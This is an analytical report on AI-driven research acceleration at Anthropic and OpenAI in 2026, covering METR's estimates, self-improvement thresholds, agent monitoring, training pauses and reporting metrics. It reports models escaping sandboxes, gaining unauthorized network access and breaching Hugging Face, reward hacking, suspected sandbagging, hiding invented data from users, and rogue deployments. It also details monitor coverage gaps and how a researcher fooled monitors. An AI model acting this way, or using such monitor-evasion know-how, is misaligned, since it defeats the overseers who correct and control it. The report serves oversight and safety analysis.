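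METR's study in the autumn supplied such interviews and allows a rough check. If AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the formula with a weight of 0.55 implies a labour acceleration of about 3.8. The October poll result of 12 would imply that progress was almost three times as fast, which suggests that the poll greatly overstates uplift. But with a weight of 0.25, an uplift of 12 makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to METR's figure. Employees may therefore be exaggerating, or their extra productivity may have little effect on progress. The match can only be approximate, because METR compared recent progress with a period when staff already used some AI, while the poll compared it with no AI use.

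If Redwood Research was right about the formula, its spring estimate of uplift implied that AI sped up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. thezvi reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Progress has apparently been much faster, so neither Anthropic's cautious formula nor its critics' cautious estimate of uplift should be taken as settled.

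### Has Anthropic reached its doubling threshold?

METR reported that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express. That seems to match the threshold almost exactly. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi, said that by her own reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed it already.

If only the part of the acceleration that AI caused counts, the answer is less clear. It can be calculated as

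AI's effect = 1 + AI's share of the extra speed × (total acceleration − 1).

The table uses METR's tentative estimate that AI caused 80% of the extra speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range of estimates METR obtained by analysing the benchmarks in different ways.

| Estimate | Total acceleration | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.1 | 1.08 |
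| With models from other companies included | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Total needed for an AI-caused doubling | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Highest of METR's analyses | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The main estimate falls short of the threshold, but the threshold lies well within the range. According to Infobae, METR also considered other evidence and judged that total progress could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. The 80% share of the extra speed attributed to AI is also very uncertain, and Lorica notes that other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI caused only half of the extra speed, total progress would have to triple before AI's contribution reached a doubling.

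The lower figure with other companies' models fits the argument that Anthropic was partly catching up. thezvi makes a similar point about the industry in a later post, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch AI's own index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra almost level, after a period when Anthropic had trailed. Some of the change in Anthropic's slope may therefore reflect new resources and a change of focus rather than faster research.

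METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Other causes, such as better data or more staff, remain possible.

The choice of baseline could raise or lower the estimated acceleration. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's earlier definition used 2018 to early 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was 1.3 times as fast as in the older one, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 2.5 relative to the older period. But Infobae reports that METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may also overstate progress on messier work.

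Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI had sped up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised that an analysis of where the company stood against its policy would follow within weeks.

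The public cannot repeat METR's calculation in full. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also rests partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

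### OpenAI's High level

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that threshold, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of three new models reached the High level. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nevertheless post-trained a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol received only a brief prompt, identified training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the post-training script. Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark for self-improvement.

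Running a post-training script is useful, but it covers much less than a mid-career engineer's job, so the July rating was not obviously too low. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September doesn't clearly show that the rating was too low either, since an assistant for well-defined tasks can be less useful than an experienced engineer.

thezvi describes five tests from the GPT-6.2 system card. OpenAI assigns the first two to an initial stage and the other three to a secondary one.

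| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI research experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on one task within fixed limits |
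| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model for a past machine-learning competition |

Most of these tests are engineering tasks with a fixed goal, which current models are especially good at. Internal Research Debugging is closer to everyday research, although someone has already noticed that the experiment failed. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model, but not enough to give a clear picture.

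The two GPT-6.2 models also scored very similarly on OpenAI's version of the capability index, despite substantial differences on other tests. An index like the one Anthropic relies on might therefore have missed the distinction OpenAI made. Both methods call for caution, since the two models may differ mainly on the kinds of task OpenAI chose, or the index may not capture a difference that matters for research.

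Low scores have also become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi suspects that it held back on some biology tests. A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one in a properly isolated test, so a score above a safety threshold is stronger evidence of the model's ability than a score below it.

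OpenAI also has survey evidence based on nearly the same comparison that defines its High threshold. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal survey preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This question is easier to answer than one about how many times more productive somebody has become, because respondents don't have to imagine working without AI altogether or choose a number.

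If the 28 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to almost 100% of researchers. But answers from a few very similar colleagues, or from people who volunteered because they liked the model, would give OpenAI weaker evidence than this interval suggests. Researchers could also prefer the agent for its convenience, even if a human engineer would eventually contribute more. An agent is available at night, can work on several tasks at once and needs no career advice, while an engineer may take months to become useful.

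In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that six people with agents are equal to ten without. By that measure, agents add the equivalent of four people to a team of six, or two thirds of an engineer per person. At first, this seems less favourable than a gain of one whole engineer per person.

Both results can be right. An average OpenAI colleague may contribute more than a new mid-career assistant, and losing existing colleagues is different from not gaining another one. The 28 researchers also judged the newest internal model, while the larger survey covered frontier coding agents. Together, the results suggest that the best agents are at or near the High level for many researchers, which is consistent with the system-card decision.

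OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally deployed* model at the High level, which leaves open whether an earlier internal model, such as the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, had already reached it. When a model first reached that level matters because a model can speed up research or interfere with it before being released to customers. OpenAI warns that a model could alter evaluation code, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments, and that such work might look ordinary and pass review.

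OpenAI expanded its monitoring for such behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before its release. Applying a self-improvement threshold at the first review makes more sense than waiting for a public system card.

### Better measures or a moving bar

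The companies had good reasons to replace many of the old tests. A 52-fold speedup of a tiny training program is weak evidence of whether a model could replace a researcher, and raising the required speedup further would not have helped. Measures of overall progress are closer to the harm the policies are meant to prevent. OpenAI kept the High level, rated a model as having reached it, and released the model with additional safeguards, which suggests that companies do not always change a threshold when a model approaches it.

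Anthropic's record is more mixed. Its early commitment to sabotage reports suggests that it wanted safeguards in place before the tests became useless. It also gave METR access to evidence that made it look closer to its threshold than its own published figures did, and the findings were published. But the new threshold depends on choices Anthropic can make after seeing the results, including the baseline, the break point, the benchmarks and how much credit to give AI. Changing almost any of these can move the current estimate from one side of two to the other.

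The old tests measured the wrong thing, but anyone could compare a score with a number that Anthropic had set in advance. The need for better measures explains why Anthropic changed the evidence it uses, but not why it removed its pledge to pause, since saturated tests didn't require that. A company could have adopted the slope of an index and still promised to stop if progress doubled before its safeguards were ready.

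The report McCandlish promised could help distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic states a baseline, publishes a rule for dividing credit between people and AI, and applies both unchanged to later models, the doubling threshold could be a real improvement on the tests it replaced. If Anthropic instead introduces another measure just as the current estimate reaches two, the case that it has moved the threshold will be much stronger.

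## Supervising an automated step and taking it back

A company that hands a step to an agent still has to limit what the agent can do and be able to stop it. Suppose the sparse-attention team lets an agent monitor its training runs, a task that OpenAI's agents complete unaided 79% of the time. Before the agent starts, the team has to set rules like the hypothetical ones in the table.

| Decision | Possible rule for the monitoring agent |
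|---|---|
| Access | It can read logs and restart failed machines, but cannot change the training data or reach the internet |
| Checks before an action | Software approves each restart, and a person approves any request to end the run |
| Records for later review | An AI reviewer reads every transcript, and people read a random sample |
| Authority to stop the agent | Anyone on call can stop it at once, but only the head of the team can restart it |
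| New tests | The team tests the agent again after any change to the model, its tools or its instructions |

Checking an action beforehand matters most when it is hard to undo, such as deleting a saved model. Later review can find problems that no single action reveals. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. A check on which tools the model could use would probably have approved every action.

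The agent also needs to be told what it may not do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that the model has no access. If such a claim is false, the agent has no rule against using the access it has. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task as intended often look for other ways to finish it.

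### A billion decisions

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show why people cannot do most of this checking themselves. The company had about 30,000 agents running at once. On its most-used platform, an automated check examined every action before the agent carried it out. The check made over a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. Spending ten seconds on each of a billion decisions would take about 1,400 people a year of full-time work.

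Anthropic's later review of transcripts flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a person. If each transcript took half an hour to read, those 50 would take 25 hours a week, and reading all 100,000 would require 1,250 full-time staff.

A low block rate may mean that agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the check misses most of what they try. Both columns in this made-up example show the same block rate over a billion actions.

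| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 2,300 | 11,300 |
| Total blocked | 21,300 | 21,300 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1,000 | 90,000 |

Reading a random sample of approved actions would hardly help to tell the two apart, because even with the poor check only about one approved action in 11,000 would be harmful. Planting harmful actions, as is done with errors in code review, would be much quicker.

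Sampling works better for the transcripts that never reach a person. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of pass marks, if people read 300 of these at random and found no problem, there could still be up to 1,000 serious cases a week, 20 times the number of transcripts people now see. To rule out more than 50 missed cases a week, people would have to read about 6,000 transcripts without finding a serious case.

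A search can also miss an incident because it doesn't cover the right transcripts. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that, it later found, contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan.

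Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier that blocks dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. Monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. Anthropic concluded that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, which is a good reason to add a check that looks only at the actions.

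### OpenAI's monitoring and what it costs

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI already monitored many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the incident began. They therefore could not have caught it at the start, however accurate they were.

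OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced afterwards. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which read the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

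Under this rule, anyone who wants to continue the work must justify doing so. The rule also means a serious problem could continue for about an hour after the system finds it. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 720 actions in that time, so the most dangerous actions still need to be checked beforehand.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, monitored agents could therefore do about 17% less work than unmonitored ones (1 − 1/1.2). In the earlier example of a pass mark, where using the model took the equivalent of half an hour, monitoring would add at most six minutes, far less than the hour a person spent checking the code.

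Two results suggest that the new system works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test was easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. In September, a model in training reached the internet without permission. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one incident, but nobody had prepared the monitors for it.

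The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during a pilot review, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

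People also have to act on what monitoring finds. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments (the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns). Sending people more alerts would not have solved either problem.

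### Five withdrawals of permission

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or restricted work they had previously allowed. OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Withdrawal | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
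| OpenAI, container service, 20 July | Discovery that agents had compromised research systems | Service for running code during training | Temporary; a limited replacement followed "fairly quickly" | Tighter restrictions and a review of each workload |
| OpenAI, RL pause, announced 18 August | The same incident | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, security tests and wider monitoring |
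| OpenAI, limits on Astra, 7 August | Preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities | Astra work outside the most secure environments | No fixed end | Each workload had to meet the new security standard |
| OpenAI, September pause | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
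| Anthropic, RL environments, summer | Claude's unauthorized access to real systems | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Real-time monitoring, plus manual review for some environments |

OpenAI's two-week pause covered only some research. Some workloads resumed under stronger controls, while others stayed on hold. The hold on its largest planned RL run was not limited to two weeks and was still in place on 26 August. Anthropic also paused cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and, briefly, its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

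The limits on Astra show that restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. In the week after they took effect, other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class models lost. The percentage changes (down 59.2% for Astra, up 17.2% for the others) imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra before the limits (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). Astra's share of the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell from about 26% to 11%, but total computing power for that work fell by only about 2%.

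OpenAI wanted to keep a potentially dangerous model in more secure environments, and the limits can do that even if other research moves to less capable models. A company that wanted to slow AI development as a whole would also have to limit total computing power.

The September pause ended on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the trigger to 2 September, but counting back 11 days from the restart points to 20 September. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, an arrangement that OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as "an offline world".

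OpenAI reported that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is a narrower claim than that no route exists, and it depends on how well the agents searched. OpenAI also set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met that condition.

Such work takes people away from other projects. Starting in April, before the incidents became known, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Teams could return to their previous work only after meeting strict criteria. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and OpenAI found that this growth accelerated significantly after its response to the July incident.

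Pausing training does not undo what a model has already learned. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. It went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments that had encouraged it. This was possible only because Anthropic had kept the earlier version and noticed the problem soon enough. Going back after three weeks would have meant discarding about seven times as much training.

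### Whether the rules existed beforehand

Written rules covered some of these withdrawals better than others. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of systems with Critical capabilities. This gave OpenAI a clear basis for restricting Astra, and it acted on preliminary evidence.

The rules fit the July incident less well. The lower level, High, requires safeguards before deployment, but OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, was written mainly for externally deployed models, but it also applies in some cases to internal models that might get around oversight, so it may have covered the risk.

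OpenAI had an incident response plan. After July it added clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough. On 6 September, two weeks before the next pause began, it promised in writing to slow or stop work whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it set no measurable trigger.

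Other companies' policies have the same limitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are insufficient for a model's risks. But a company may not discover that its safeguards were insufficient until after an incident. Anthropic had also dropped its general pledge to pause in such cases by the time its own incidents came to light.

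A useful rule for withdrawal would specify an observable event, such as any unauthorized internet connection, and which work must stop when it happens. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close for a single activity, but it does not specify whether a company should also pause all similar training, as OpenAI did in September.

### What the capability tests had missed

Passing a capability test shows that a model can do a task, but reveals little about what it will do when it gets stuck. OpenAI's July incident began during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software. The agents behaved worst on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, there were 198 such tasks out of 898. They made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

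A handover test usually contains only tasks that people know how to solve. A model that passes them all may still behave badly when a real task is impossible. The sparse-attention team could include a few tasks with no permitted solution and require the agent to stop and report the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to train or test their models this way.

Anthropic's tests before release covered behaviour as well as ability, but they gave no warning of its incidents either. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its limits and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

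High scores during training can encourage the wrong behaviour. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could get rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model was then willing to attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce much worse behaviour elsewhere. It does not show that this caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not consider it the only cause.

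OpenAI used evidence about capability to restrict Astra before the model caused an incident. But a developer needs separate tests of how an agent behaves while it works.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases, which are structured arguments, to safety-critical industries.

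A safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: the model is unlikely to leave its sandbox, monitors would catch it if it did, and people could stop it before it caused serious harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose the model breaks out in one run in 1,000 and the monitors miss one breakout in ten. If the two failures are independent, one run in 10,000 will lead to an unnoticed escape, and a company with 5,000 runs a year should expect one every two years. If whatever breaks the sandbox also disables the monitors, the rate is one in 1,000, and the company should expect five a year. A safety case that multiplied the two rates without testing for shared weaknesses could therefore understate the rate of unnoticed escapes tenfold.

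The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof records of what agents do, alerts to a person on call and an automatic pause for a run that appears dangerous. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and to set thresholds for blocking further work.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The September guidelines cover only RL training. A coding agent that researchers use every day could do just as much damage, but it falls under other rules, including the safety reviews before internal use and release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board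 oversees them.

### Testing again after a change

A safety case applies to a particular model in a particular setting, so a change to either can make it out of date. When Anthropic simulated its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in similarly harmful ways about 30% of the time, which is still far too high for an agent with access to real systems. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models always correctly described the setting as simulated before acting.

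Behaviour can also change while a model is in training. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during one run that contributed to the July incident. Catching the increase in time to stop it would have required testing during the run, not just at the start or end.

A model may need new tests when the software around it changes. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A developer could therefore greatly underestimate the risk if it tested a model in its customer product and then gave it to researchers without the same software and instructions.

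The monitors also need new tests when the model changes. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat in its reasoning. A monitor that caught 95% of planted errors from the old model might catch far fewer from a new model that writes down less of its reasoning. Stronger models may also find weaknesses in a sandbox that earlier ones could not, so OpenAI uses its strongest models to test its own sandboxing.

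Repeating every test after every change would be very slow. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt its system and reviewed the environments. It flagged over 10% of them and required each one it repaired to pass a new review. That same month, it announced two Claude models nine days apart, which left too little time for a review of that length between releases. A developer could run a short set of tests on conduct, containment and monitoring after every change, and run the full set only for new models or wider access. Until a new model has passed, the old one can keep doing the step.

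## Public reporting, outside evaluators and law

AI companies run their tests for handing work to AI, research agents and safety checks internally, usually well before the public can use the resulting model. Anyone who studies only released models therefore learns late, if at all, which steps companies have handed to AI. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, depended partly on unreleased models, and Anthropic staff were already using the most capable one for their own research.

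Problems also appear before release. In July, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, despite being told to keep them private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a model used for research could bury inconvenient results or steer the researchers working with it towards false leads. Either would affect later models even if the company never released the first one.

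Company reports fill only part of this gap. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

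The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. The review also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

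### Anthropic's three measures

In September, Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish three measurements to minimise "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. The first is the share of AI research led by AI, which Anthropic's automation index measures. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own records, with a third party validating the result.

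Companies may want this share to look high to impress investors or low to reassure a regulator. A company could easily avoid reporting full autonomy by having a person approve everything without reading it. The work would then stay at AL4, where AI leads under supervision, even though nobody was supervising. A validator would need to see how long people spent on approvals and how often they refused one.

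The second measurement, of agent oversight, has three parts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026): how much agent activity the monitors cover, how quickly they examine it and how often they escalate a case. Anthropic reported full coverage on its most-used internal platform. A company could keep that figure at 100% by moving risky work elsewhere. If it monitored all 30,000 agents on one platform and none of 10,000 agents on others, its overall coverage would be 75%. The excluded activity can be the most important part. OpenAI's July incident began in evaluations that its monitors did not cover.

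The third measurement is how a company divides its computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work, which includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Within AI-driven research, the safety share was about 12%. If AI-driven research is part of the AI research total and Anthropic counted safety work the same way in both, AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, because at half its safety work would already account for the full 6%.

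Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A company could also change the result by picking a week in which it was testing a model for release, or by relabeling work. If 3% of its computing went to evaluations that served both safety and product development, counting them as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 9% without changing any research.

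Safety work could grow even as its share of research computing fell. If total research computing doubled while the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, the computing used for safety would grow by a third. Publishing the absolute amounts would show whether this had happened, but it would also reveal to competitors how much computing power the company has.

### Mandatory reporting and a wider set of metrics

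OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track signs of recursive self-improvement and report them publicly. Its November report groups these signs into inputs to research, the research process and the resulting improvements in models. In a forum post about the September report, a member of OpenAI's team argued that by default only a few companies would see recursive self-improvement happening, and asked readers which graphs might do more harm than good if published.

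A reporting duty would prevent a company from withholding its numbers when they became alarming. It would achieve much less if each company could choose its own indicators or revise its methods at will. For example, OpenAI changed how it estimated agents' success between its first two reports. A law could require a company that changes its method to report results from both the old and new methods for at least one period, so that readers could see how much of the change in results came from the method.

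*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and oversight. The table shows a selection, and its last column gives hypothetical ways a company could make its results look better.

| Metric | What it would reveal | How a company could improve the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Which important choices depend on AI | Have a manager sign decisions that an agent has in effect made |
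| Researchers' use of time | Whether people spend the time they save on oversight or on more capable models | Record ordinary debugging as oversight |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors got past the checks | Investigate only errors that users noticed |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems act against the company's controls | Search fewer transcripts |
| Agents' permissions | What agents can do without asking | Restrict each agent but let it pass work to one with wider access |
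| Number of researchers | Whether AI replaces staff, and in which fields | Move staff to an outside contractor |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money moves from people to computing and other capital | Reclassify some costs |

Even an accurately reported figure can mislead. Suppose a company spends $1.6 billion on research computing and $400 million on researchers' pay, so its capital share is 80%. If pay rises to $600 million, the share falls to about 73%, even though AI does as much of the work as before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. They would be especially concerned if AI took a larger role in high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in AI-produced research.

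They also define an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Suppose 1,000 code changes a month need careful review and people review 900. AI then triples the number of changes to 3,000, while better tools double the number of reviews to 1,800. The company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its oversight, but the number of unreviewed changes would have grown from 100 to 1,200.

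Some of these metrics could reveal trade secrets or details about individuals, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which might publish averages for the whole industry. An average would protect a company's secrets but could hide a problem at one company. If AI made 5% of high-stakes decisions at three companies and 45% at a fourth, the average would be 15%. Governments would still need to look at each company separately.

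Staff surveys are inexpensive and can cover questions that automatic records don't. METR (2026) recommends defining precisely what the survey should estimate, and asking managers or people who study productivity rather than individual researchers. This would avoid some of the problems with Anthropic's informal polls, although managers may also have reasons to report a gain.

### Two thresholds for autonomous research

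Reporting is more useful if everybody knows what should follow from a result. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two safety thresholds and the measures developers should have in place before reaching them. The proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking.

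| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Losing AI agents would cost a company more productivity in software research than laying off half of its engineers and researchers | AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help |
| Indicators | Amount of code agents write, ability to do work that takes people weeks, staff reports of how helpful agents are | Overlapping signs, because research automation may coincide with rapid improvement |
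| Responses | Understand the safety-critical details of training and testing; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Quickly tell the home government about potentially catastrophic risks; prevent insiders, outsiders and AI systems from stealing critical software |

In a survey, OpenAI asked its research staff a question close to the definition of Threshold One. The median answer was 40% of headcount, slightly less than the half that the definition requires. The question was about teams rather than the whole company, and about a temporary loss, so the answers do not establish whether OpenAI has reached the threshold. But a regulator could ask all companies a question that matches the definition exactly, and repeat it every few months.

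Threshold Two is much more demanding. Clymer and colleagues suggest one year as an example of rapid improvement, and define catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to reach those capabilities with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. METR's November findings fall well short of this threshold, since Anthropic's research still advanced mainly through AI assistance to expert staff.

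These thresholds do not oblige anyone to act. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools", but they want preparations to begin early because most of the safety practices take more than two years to put in place. They also advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. Their advice applies to any company whose own models rate the extent of automation or review most of the evidence about what its agents do.

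### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An outside evaluator can check the records behind a company's claims. The broadest attempt so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models for it, along with nonpublic information about how they used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program or making code more efficient, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgement. These findings support the pattern in the companies' own data, but METR also used its own tests, so its conclusion depends less on what researchers chose to delegate.

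The report also examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents working without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the May finding is now weak evidence about current models.

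A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring software. The researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This suggests that Anthropic's monitoring depended heavily on access to a model's reasoning, which an outsider could hardly have learned from a published block rate.

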